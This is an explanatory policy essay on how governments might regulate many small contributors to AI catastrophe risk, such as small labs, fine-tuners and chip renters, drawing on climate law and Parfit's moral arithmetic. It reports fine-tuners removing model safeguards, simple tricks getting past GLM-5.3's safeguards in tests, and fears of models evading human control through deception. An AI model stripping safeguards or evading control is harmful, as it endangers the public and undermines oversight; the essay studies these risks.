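# Governing many small contributors to AI risk: exemptions, levies, pooled liability and enforcement

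## What counts as a small contributor to AI risk?

A small contributor to AI risk is a person or organisation whose own activity adds very little to the yearly chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Most AI safety law applies to a handful of companies that build the largest models. Thousands of small laboratories, people who modify models published by others, and firms that rent out computer chips may together add a good deal of risk. Governments have faced this problem before with farm pollution, greenhouse gases and oil spills, and they have much the same choices here. They can leave small contributors alone, charge them, make them pay for damage, or police them.

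### A lab, a hobbyist and a landlord

Arcee AI, a company in San Francisco, has 30 employees. In early 2026 it spent $20 million of the just under $50 million it had raised on a single 33-day training run, VentureBeat reported. The run produced Trinity Large, a language model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). The model uses about 13 billion of them for any given token (a word or a piece of one). *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes training it on 17 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia chips, in a cluster managed by another company, Prime Intellect.

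A lab of this kind could add new abilities to those already in circulation. Trinity's reasoning version scored 91.9 on PinchBench, a test of how well models carry out tasks on their own, where Anthropic's far more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.3. The gap was wider on a standard software engineering test, 63.2 against 75.6. Stronger models have come out since, and neither score shows that Trinity is dangerous, but thirty people with rented chips got fairly close to the leading models of the time. Sirovatka and colleagues explain that most of the cluster time went to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. This left time for only a light round of post-training before the first release, and post-training is when developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

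A hobbyist can start from somebody else's model. In July 2026 Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's company, released Inkling, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the learned parameters) and run or alter the copy. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the full weights are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and the company also offers a service for fine-tuning Inkling. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples to change its behaviour or abilities.

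A hobbyist who spends a weekend fine-tuning Inkling on a few thousand pages of crime fiction may end up with a model that no longer refuses questions about poisons, whether or not they wanted that. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites several teams that undid a model's safety training at low cost while keeping most of its ability, and one team that found ordinary, harmless training data can weaken the safeguards by accident. Other people remove safeguards on purpose and publish the result. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports at least 1,055 producers of such models.

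So a hobbyist typically adds risk by removing a safeguard, though they can also add a new ability. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Davidson and others of ways to improve a model after training. Most of the methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The hobbyist also can't recall a model after sharing it. A hosting site can delete the file, which stops casual users, but as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, determined ones can still find a copy that somebody saved or reposted.

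A compute provider is a firm that rents out the chips on which other people train and run models. One example is Lintasarta, an Indonesian IT company that belongs to the telecoms operator Indosat. Data Center Dynamics reported at the launch of its GPU Merdeka service that each server had eight Nvidia H100 chips. A provider can add to AI risk without building any model itself, by supplying unmonitored capacity that customers can use out of a regulator's sight.

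In another case from Indonesia, a Shanghai start-up gained access to 2,300 Nvidia chips that the United States does not want sold to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal investigation. A company in Jakarta operated the chips. The arrangement was legal and the start-up works on finance and health applications, so the case itself is not very worrying, but a later customer might use such chips for something more dangerous. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), providers already record chip-hours and power draw to bill their customers, but a regulator cannot verify or enforce a rule that depends on how much computing a developer has done unless it can see some of that information.

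### Catastrophe, and who bears the cost

Risk is usually defined as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Catastrophic risks involve the most severe harms, such as mass deaths, the failure of systems that a whole country depends on, or permanent loss of human control over an AI system. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, and President Trump later revoked, illustrates some of the ways people fear such harms could happen. As quoted in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, it covered models that could make it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Fake pornography made with modified image models also does serious harm, but not on this scale.

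Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from fine-tuners "surprisingly scarce" even for everyday harms, perhaps because it is hard to prove that the harm would not have happened without the modification. There is no track record for catastrophes. Calling a contribution "very small" is therefore a judgement about what could happen, and two careful people's estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

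An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders, such as smoke from a factory chimney. AI risk is also an externality. Developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks from their models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The crime-fiction hobbyist enjoys a livelier model but bears almost none of the harm if a stranger uses it to plan a poisoning. When such harm comes from many minor sources, it is a diffuse externality.

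### Small firm, small model, small share

"Small" can describe the firm, the model or the share of the risk, and discussions of AI law slide easily from one to another.

A small firm, such as Arcee, has few employees and little money. Headcount is easy to check, and Williams and colleagues list it among the criteria a law on fine-tuners could use.

A small model is one trained with little compute, measured as the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used in training. This is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For Trinity Large, that is 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, as Inside Privacy noted, which is at least 75 times as much.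 Nanochat, a project by the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains models with far less compute than either. Fortune (2025) reported that anyone with one server and about $100 can use it to build a chatbot that answers simple questions and writes stories and poems. Karpathy compared such models to very young children.

Some laws already set thresholds by training compute, measured in FLOP. This is a reasonable first filter, since nobody expects a $100 chatbot to help build a weapon, but it is a rough one. Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run. The hobbyist's weekend of computing may be negligible, yet the resulting model has nearly all of Inkling's abilities. Whether it counts as a small model depends on whether the compute used to train Inkling is included. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. *The role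 of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that, for language models, these improvements are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months.

A small share of the risk is different again, and is best defined by the actor's marginal contribution. This is the amount by which the total chance of a catastrophe would fall if that actor stopped and everyone else carried on, so it depends on what other actors do. The first person to publish a powerful model without its safeguards may add a lot of risk, but the fiftieth to publish a similar one adds almost nothing, because anyone who wanted a copy already has one.

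These three measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a firm of ten people trains a model to design viral proteins and posts the weights online. The firm is tiny by headcount, and may well look small by FLOP count too, since the number of operations is the same whether the training data are novels or virus genomes. But if the model works, and nobody else has published one as good, the firm could account for a large part of the world's risk that year. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the larger report, 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open, so about one in seven of the best tools is both risky and free to download. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards. These ratings are enough to show that small firms with specialised models can't safely be ignored as a class,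 though they aren't evidence that anyone has misused the tools.

It makes more sense to assess AI risk by activity than by company, because one company can run both a harmless model and an unmonitored computing cluster. Indosat, which owns Lintasarta and is Indonesia's second-largest service provider, credits AI-driven automation with cutting network downtime and customer complaints, according to Fierce Network's *Indosat wants to be Asia's neocloud provider*. That use is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe such as a pandemic. But Indosat also wants to rent chips to customers across the region, and the risk from that business would need to be assessed separately.

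A government would like to know each contributor's share of the risk, but nobody can observe that directly. Lawmakers use employee numbers and FLOP instead because these can be counted, and much of the trouble with exemptions comes from that substitution.

### Why small shares are hard to govern

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a small lab has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, so even a rule that eliminated the risk would be worth only that much. If the tests, paperwork and inspections cost $50,000 a year, the rule would cost $40,000 more than it was worth, and a sensible official would not regulate the lab.

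The official then reaches the same answer for every other lab. With 10,000 such labs, the country bears $100 million a year of expected harm that no one decided to accept. Applying the $50,000 rule to all of them still wouldn't be worthwhile, because the cost also grows with the number of labs, to $500 million. The total harm is large enough to be worth reducing, but doing so would require a measure that provides most of the safety for much less per lab. At $2,000 a lab, such a measure would cost $20 million and avoid up to $100 million of harm.

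The real figures are unknown, and regulation would do harm beyond the compliance costs. Fine-tuners do useful work that the original developers lack the capacity and specialist knowledge to do, such as adapting a model to a minority language or to medical notes. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation often weighs most on small firms. Some would leave the market, and some would ignore the rules because they think enforcement unlikely. Others would try to comply and fail, because a fine-tuner who knows little about how the original model was developed may be unable to tell how a modification has changed it.

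The benefit of regulating one actor can also be smaller than its apparent share of the risk. A customer whom one compute provider turns away can split the job among several others. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that developers may also move to less regulated providers abroad. Strict rules for a single Indonesian landlord might therefore drive away its tenants while barely changing global risk.

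Governments have four broad responses. They can set a de minimis threshold, below which the law exempts contributions because they look too small to regulate. They can charge a Pigouvian levy equal to the expected harm an activity imposes on others, which would be $10,000 a year for the imaginary lab. They can rely on liability, so that those who cause a catastrophe pay for it, either alone or through a pool that many contributors fund. Or they can write safety rules and enforce them, either on each lab, hobbyist and landlord or upstream, on the few suppliers they all depend on.

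## How much of the risk comes from small contributors?

Nobody knows what share of the risk of an AI catastrophe comes from small contributors. Researchers have measured factors that should affect it, such as how many people publish models without safeguards, how quickly new abilities reach the public, and who owns the chips. These measurements give a fairly good idea of how many small contributors there are and what resources they have, but it is much harder to infer the chance that any of them will cause a disaster.

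### People who remove safeguards

The most detailed count of modified models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for telltale words and found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that each hold one model or dataset). GPT-5 then classified 12,360 of them as linked to the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 were original models, made by deliberately removing a model's safeguards, and 8,164 were compressed copies of such models, which run more easily on ordinary computers. The rest were harmful datasets and blends of several models.

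At least 1,055 producers made original models. Of these, 61% published only one, while 22 producers made 31% of the total, or about 49 each. Copying is more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts published compressed copies, but three of them made 52% of the copies. Other people made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models. 10a Labs also cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 uncensored models, in which the top 5% of producers made 60%. About a quarter of the producers also publish copies, so a regulator worried about this group would face roughly 1,800 accounts in all, but a few dozen of them publish a large share of the models and copies.

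The group is growing, though. Producers made about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates the job came out, and about 338 a month afterwards. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055 in less than five months.

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The search also missed other hosting sites, private repositories and anything unpublished. Counting repositories gives weak and powerful models equal weight, which is a bigger problem for estimating catastrophic risk. About 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, and most of these are probably too weak to help much with a catastrophe. 10a Labs did find signs of bad intent in 1,643 applications that use uncensored models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, but their purposes were mostly ordinary crimes such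 as hacking and fraud.

An earlier count can't serve as a baseline for measuring growth because it used a different definition. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face in August 2025. They counted any model that lacks safeguards, including those that never had any. Their most popular example, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is an original release by the French company Mistral with over 19 million downloads. 10a Labs looked for models whose safeguards somebody had removed, so the small difference between the earlier count and the later figure of 12,360 isn't evidence of slow growth.

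Lin and colleagues used a different method, mapping how 17,104 models descended from one another and from known datasets, then training a program to infer from these links which models lacked safeguards. They tested a random sample of 84 models the program flagged, and all were uncensored. With a sample that size, the error rate among flagged models could still be about 3.5%, and the test doesn't show how many uncensored models the program missed.

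Neither survey shows how much people use the work of small developers in general. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, come closer with Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They excluded every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed about a million of the site's 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads. This suggests that most people who publish a model there have very few users.

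Small developers have gained ground among the models that people do use. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than 50% over a few years. Longpre and colleagues credited each adapted model to the developer of the original, so repackaging doesn't explain the rise. But these downloads cover uses from translation to image generation, nearly all of them harmless, so the rise doesn't show whether risk has also spread to smaller developers.

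### What a small model can do

Small models can do damage, and the size needed for a given ability is falling. In *Small models, big threats*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) collected scores for over 5,000 open models on six standard tests of skills such as reasoning and mathematics. The model size needed for an average score of 35%, a middling result given that the best was 52%, fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the tests, in which case the real improvement was smaller.

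Puri then estimated how much computing a criminal would need. He started from real campaigns, including disinformation around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. He broke each campaign into the posts, images and recordings it would take, and measured the computing needed to generate them with models of under 30 billion parameters. Because details such as the length of a fake voicemail were uncertain, he repeated the calculation many times with different values. Most of the estimates fell within the capacity of a single older Nvidia chip or a high-end Apple desktop. Ten of the Nvidia chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover the highest estimates.

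These campaigns are frauds and disinformation, and none is a catastrophe in the sense used here, which limits what the result can show about catastrophic risk. A network of fake accounts needs a lot of passable text and works almost as well if one post in ten is nonsense, whereas someone trying to make a pathogen needs correct answers to hard questions, and one wrong answer may ruin the attempt. Puri also measured only the computing, and concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns.

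*Open-weight models*, a running list of work by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 analysis in which models that fit on a consumer graphics card caught up with the best models within a year. If that pace holds, an ability that first appears in a leading company's data centre, including one that could contribute to a catastrophe, could run on a home computer about a year later. This might not hold for every ability, because small models have less room to store obscure facts, which some dangerous tasks may depend on.

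### How long abilities take to spread

Few of the companies behind the best open-weight models are small. Moonshot and Z.ai are leading Chinese developers, and Amazon is one of the largest companies in the world. Their releases determine what a hobbyist or a thirty-person lab can start from, so the lag between the best closed model and the best open one is roughly how long it takes a new ability to reach small contributors.

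On tests of general ability, the best open-weight model is about three or four months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the lag was 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published its weights in early November, and the lag grows until someone releases a better open model.

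Epoch AI, which combines many tests into its own index, found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on how long a task models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its figure is close to Epoch's. Epoch had estimated about three months in October 2025, so there is no clear sign that the gap in general ability is closing.

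Researchers have tracked hacking more closely than any other dangerous ability, and the lag there is longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short security tasks and a simulated attack on a company network, which it expected to take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the best open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, gave a slightly higher figure. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held, after Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

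A model only a few months behind the leaders can be far less capable if the leaders have just made a jump. In the summer of 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models achieved the worst outcome, in which the attacker can run any code they like on the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

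*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) described an open model from Z.ai that could build complete cyberattacks without human help, five months after Anthropic announced the first model with that ability. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so one might discount their account somewhat. But Epoch AI ran its own test and found that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, which many hobbyists could afford.

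Test scores may overstate how capable open models are compared with closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. Companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released, as Raschka notes, which would make the true gap longer. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run company.

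None of these studies measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against generalizing from its results to other abilities. The hacking figures are also a poor guide to biology because some of the riskiest biological tools are already free to download, so there may be no better closed tool for them to lag behind.

### Who owns the chips

Computing power is far more concentrated than model-making. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Small compute providers must own much less than the remaining 29%, because that share also includes Chinese companies, large specialist cloud firms and some of the leading AI developers.

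Nobody has a full breakdown of the rest. Epoch AI assigns a "significant minority" of the world's capacity to owners it lists only as "Other". Its method works best for the biggest buyers. Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data centre revenue, and Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' own spending figures. Such data contain little information about providers the size of Lintasarta, the Indonesian firm described earlier.

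Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Most leading developers rent the chips they train on, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and so do small ones. A hobbyist can rent from Amazon as easily as from a small provider in Jakarta. Epoch began estimating who uses the chips in September 2026, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers only five of the largest developers.

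The share held by everyone else has fallen, but small providers almost certainly have more chips than before. When a group's share drops from 37% to 29%, its holdings still grow if the total rises by more than about 28%. The total has risen much faster than that. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

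Concentration limits who can train a leading model from scratch, since that takes huge numbers of chips for weeks or months. It does little to limit fine-tuning, which is far cheaper. Its effect on running the strongest open models is somewhere in between. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, too many for a home computer, so most users will need to rent hardware.

Small sites can also pool their chips over the internet. In late 2024, Prime Intellect used machines across three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb given earlier, the training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a twentieth as much as Arcee's Trinity Large and less than a thousandth as much as the largest runs of 2025.

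The main obstacle to training a model across scattered sites is communication. Chips in one building constantly swap updates over very fast cables, and ordinary internet connections are too slow for this. Scattered sites can instead train separately for a while and then combine their results. INTELLECT-1, which was trained this way, is two years old, so it sets a minimum for what the approach can do today. Even if scattered sites never match the leading developers, they could weaken any rule that relies on spotting large data centres.

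### Two readings of the evidence

On one reading, a few leading developers account for nearly all the risk. New abilities appear first in their models, sometimes by a wide margin, as the Chrome tests showed. People who worry about losing control of an AI system mostly worry about the most capable ones running in large numbers, which few organisations can afford. A delay of a few months before others get similar models can also help defenders. Fasano and colleagues recount that Anthropic at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. An attacker who gets a similar model five months later may find some of those vulnerabilities fixed.

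The other reading is that dangerous abilities reach everyone within months, so small contributors matter more each year. Even if the lag stays the same, the danger can grow as leading models improve. If those models become able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, a six-month lag means that anyone can download that ability six months later, and the release can't be undone. The number of people who strip out safeguards is also rising, and the models available to them are much better than in 2024.

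Which reading is right depends a good deal on how quickly defences improve. Software companies can fix a flaw in days or weeks, which puts an attacker with last year's model at a disadvantage. Such an attacker can still succeed before a fix reaches users, and GLM-5.3 built its attacks on Firefox from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent out. Defences against biological weapons improve much more slowly. A country can't vaccinate its population or rebuild its hospitals in six months, so an ability that was dangerous in June will still be dangerous in December. The first reading therefore seems stronger for hacking and loss of control, and the second for biological weapons.

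Even if the second reading is correct, each hobbyist may still add little risk. Hobbyists can only modify what others have published, and a new copy adds little when many similar ones already exist. Much of the growing risk may come from the large companies that release the weights.

### Why nobody has measured the shares

There has been no AI catastrophe, so small contributors' share of the risk can't be estimated from past cases, the way an insurer uses millions of accidents to work out which drivers cause the most. Everyday AI harms are a poor substitute, because the people who run voice-cloning scams are probably not the ones who would release a pathogen, and the two groups need different things from a model.

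Without a record, an analyst has to estimate the risk from its parts. For each group of actors, the analyst would need to know what their models can do, how many people would try to misuse them, and how often safeguards and outside defences would fail. Researchers have measured what models can do reasonably well, at least for hacking, but the other quantities are mostly guesswork. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that it is hard even to find out who uses open-weight models and for what, because no one can monitor them centrally. One download may sit unused on a laptop or supply a service with thousands of customers.

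Even with perfect information, it would be hard to define each contributor's share of the risk. For example, a terrorist group might carry out an attack using a model that a large company published, after a hobbyist removed its safeguards and a small provider rented out the chips without asking questions. If the attack needed all three contributors, removing any one of them would have prevented it. Each one's marginal contribution is then the whole risk, and the three shares add up to 300%. But if a second provider would have rented out equivalent chips, the first provider's marginal contribution drops to zero, even though its behavior is the same.

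Anyone charting AI risk by actor would first have to choose a rule for dividing joint responsibility, and different reasonable rules would give very different charts. A regulator can ask the narrower question of how much the risk would fall if everyone in a group stopped doing a particular thing. That question has a definite answer, even if the answer is uncertain.

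## When can a tiny contribution be ignored?

A small lab that wants an exemption from a new safety law can argue that its share of the total risk is tiny, so regulating it would barely change the total. Legal scholars writing about climate policy call this a one percent argument, although the share is often far below one percent.

The argument for ignoring tiny contributions is sometimes sound. If two companies create 95% of a risk and a hundred others create the rest, a government can regulate the two, leave the hundred alone and give up little safety. The scholars reply that the argument fails when the problem can't be solved without regulating small contributors. Each of them can then truthfully say that its own contribution is tiny, but a government that exempts them all leaves the problem unsolved.

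Regulating one lab may barely reduce the overall problem, but that is a weak reason to exempt it. A regulator needs to compare the reduction with the cost of the rule, not with the size of the whole problem. Even a 0.05% cut in a $10 billion yearly loss is worth $5 million a year.

Whether a contribution looks large or small also depends on the total it is compared with. In January 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule that treated any industry with 3% or less of the country's greenhouse gas emissions as insignificant, regardless of any other factor. Spalding and Hales (2021), in *The Uses of Climate Change Attribution Science*, pointed out that oil refineries fell just below the threshold, at 2.7%, yet their emissions exceeded those of nearly four-fifths of the world's countries. Spalding and Hales work for the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted the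 refineries regulated. A court struck the rule down within months because the EPA had not given the public proper notice of it, so the judges never decided whether 3% was a sensible threshold.

People also apply this argument to much larger sources. In February 2026 the EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, in *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*. It mainly argued that it lacked the legal authority to set them, but according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations*, it also reasoned that eliminating vehicle emissions would have no more than a "de minimis impact" on global temperature and sea level. British opponents of climate policy argue that the United Kingdom has little reason to act because it produces less than 1% of global emissions, as Redmond-King describes in *The 1% fallacy*.

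People accept such arguments partly because they tend to treat very small numbers as zero, which is reasonable in daily life. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) allowed that someone might sensibly ignore a one-in-a-million risk of causing a single death. But he thought nuclear engineers would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance, each day, that a reactor component fails and causes a catastrophe. A country with 100 reactors, each with 1,000 such components, would run that risk a million times in ten days, and would more likely than not have a catastrophe in that time. Parfit concluded that a small chance has to count when the stakes are very high or when people will take the chance very many times. Both conditions hold if thousands of small labs could each cause an AI catastrophe.

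### Two thousand small actors

As an example with invented figures, suppose 2,000 actors each have an independent 1 in 200,000 chance every year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion.

Call the individual chance *p* and the number of actors *n*. A given actor gets through the year without causing a catastrophe with probability 1 − *p*, or 0.999995. All of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 0.990. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

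1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.999995^2,000 ≈ 0.00995

That is about 1% a year, and it comes to roughly 9.5% over ten years.

Suppose a legislature ignores any actor whose yearly risk is under 1 in 100,000. Each of the 2,000 actors is at half that level, so the law exempts them all and leaves the entire 1% in place. The law also doesn't limit the number of exempt actors, and with 20,000 of them just under the threshold, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 18% a year.

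Each actor in the example accounts for only 0.05% of the aggregate risk, but its expected harm is $5 million a year, 500 times that of the imaginary lab with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. A $50,000 rule cost more than it was worth for that lab, but here it would be well worth its cost if it removed even a tenth of the risk. Both labs could truthfully call their risk tiny, so that description doesn't help a regulator decide which one the rule should cover.

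The example depends heavily on the actors failing independently. If all 2,000 build on the same published model and share its flaws, they may tend to fail in the same years. If they always failed together, the chance of a catastrophe in any year would be only 1 in 200,000, but 2,000 failures at once might be much worse than one.

It also assumes that someone knows each actor's risk. A regulator who watched all 2,000 actors for a century would expect to see about one catastrophe, far too few to tell a lab with a 1 in 200,000 chance from one with a 1 in 50,000 chance. The regulator would therefore have to rely on estimates to apply a threshold of 1 in 100,000.

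### Harms that add up

In the example, the chances add up, so each actor's marginal contribution is nearly the same as its average share (the total risk divided by the number of actors). If one actor stopped, the yearly risk would fall by about 1 in 202,000. Exempting a quarter of the actors would leave about a quarter of the risk.

With other problems, the harms themselves add up. A single farm's fertiliser may do so little damage to a river that the farmer doubts it does any. Parfit invented a well-known case to test that thought. In the "Bad Old Days", a thousand torturers each had one victim, and each turned a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn made a noticeable difference, but by the end the victim was in severe pain. The torturers then changed their method, and each now presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer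 exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

Parfit called these people the Harmless Torturers and held that each acts just as wrongly as in the old days. He gave two possible explanations. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, in which case each torturer does a very small harm to each of a thousand people, which adds up to a great harm. The second is that each acts wrongly as a member of a group that together causes great suffering, even if no member harms anyone alone. Parfit was inclined to believe the first but recommended relying on the second, because fewer people would dispute it. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, disputes the first because he doubts that an unnoticeable increase in pain makes any sense.

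Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, considered whether imperceptible harms count, using the many people who allegedly suffered slight, imperceptible harm after the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. This question matters less for AI catastrophes, because a one in 200,000 chance of mass death is a small chance of a harm everyone would notice. Parfit thought it plausible that an imperceptible benefit is no benefit, but he did not think it plausible that a very small chance is no chance.

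### Tipping points

Some harms appear only when enough people have contributed. Kagan describes a village that lives off a small lake. The villagers can take a few extra fish without consequences, but at some unknown point one more causes the fish population to crash.

Kagan argues that each villager still has a reason to hold back, using the example of a butcher who orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. Of every 25 customers, 24 have no effect on how many chickens farmers raise and kill, and one causes an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know where the count stands has a 1 in 25 chance of causing that order, so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one chicken. More generally, if one of *n* acts triggers a harm of size *B* and nobody knows which, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n*, the same as the average share.

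Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, showed that Kagan's conclusion doesn't follow when people know something about where the tipping point is. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer should expect to cause about one more T-shirt, from a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000. But the expected effect is almost zero, because there is virtually no chance that sales will land exactly on the tipping point. Budolfson thinks that spoilage and other slack in real supply chains have much the same effect.

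Cyberattacks could work this way. Suppose a country's emergency teams can handle 100 serious attacks in a week, and the 101st causes a blackout that costs $1 billion. If, as far as anyone knows, the number of attacks is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 199, one more attack has a 1 in 200 chance of causing the blackout, so its expected cost is $5 million. If the number reliably falls between 20 and 40, one more attack adds almost nothing to the expected cost. The same is true if the range is 150 to 170, because the blackout will happen anyway.

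Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, discusses a climate version of that last case, which she takes from Budolfson. Even if one car trip pushes the atmosphere past a dangerous threshold, billions of other people are emitting too, so without that trip the world would have crossed it a tiny fraction of a second later. John Broome replied that the atmosphere is chaotic, so even that delay could change how severe a storm is. Nefsky answers that the change is as likely to make things better as worse. She does allow that a trip could matter in one case, where global emissions peak just as they reach a threshold and every trip before the peak was needed to cross it.

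That leaves a very small chance, and Nefsky doubts that it can support the moral conclusions people want. If a rich person's Sunday joyride in an SUV and a frugal person's rare drive to the woods produce the same emissions and the same enjoyment, the expected harm outweighs the enjoyment in both cases or in neither. It therefore gives no reason to condemn the joyride but not the drive to the woods.

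She has also argued that some harms have no trigger at all. In a 2011 passage that Vance quotes in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, she holds that the boundary between one outcome and a worse one can be vague, so that no single act carries the group across it, just as losing one hair never makes anybody bald. The blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), however, argues that such cases are always misdescribed, because either many of the acts each make a very small difference or a few of them trigger large ones. For catastrophes with a definite event, such as a blackout or an epidemic, the second description is usually more natural.

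A regulator can do more than a single driver or hobbyist, because a rule can change many people's behaviour at once. If attacks reliably number between 150 and 170 a week, preventing one doesn't stop the blackout, but preventing 70 does. Exempting one small contributor could therefore be harmless even though exempting the whole group would lead to a blackout. If attacks reliably number between 20 and 40, the regulator can ignore the whole group when its only concern is blackouts, as long as the total stays safely below the number that would cause one.

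### One actor who is enough

The 2,000 actors in the example were identical, but real actors differ. Suppose that 1,999 of them still have a 1 in 200,000 annual chance of causing a catastrophe, but the last has a 1 in 200 chance. The aggregate risk rises from about 1% to about 1.5% a year, and a third of it now comes from one actor, which might be the ten-person firm with a protein-design model.

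The first premise of the one percent argument is false here, because this actor's share isn't tiny. An exemption for small firms would still exempt it. An exemption based on risk would work much better than it did before. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the law would exempt 1,999 actors and still cover a third of the risk, provided that officials could identify the dangerous actor. The same threshold can therefore be useless or quite efficient, depending on how evenly the risk is spread.

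### Redundant actors

Sometimes many actors supply the same thing when one would have been enough. Suppose 50 developers publish near-identical models, and having at least one such model in circulation adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one developer withdrew its model, the other 49 would serve an attacker just as well. Each developer's marginal contribution is therefore zero, although together they add the full percentage point, an average of 0.02 points each.

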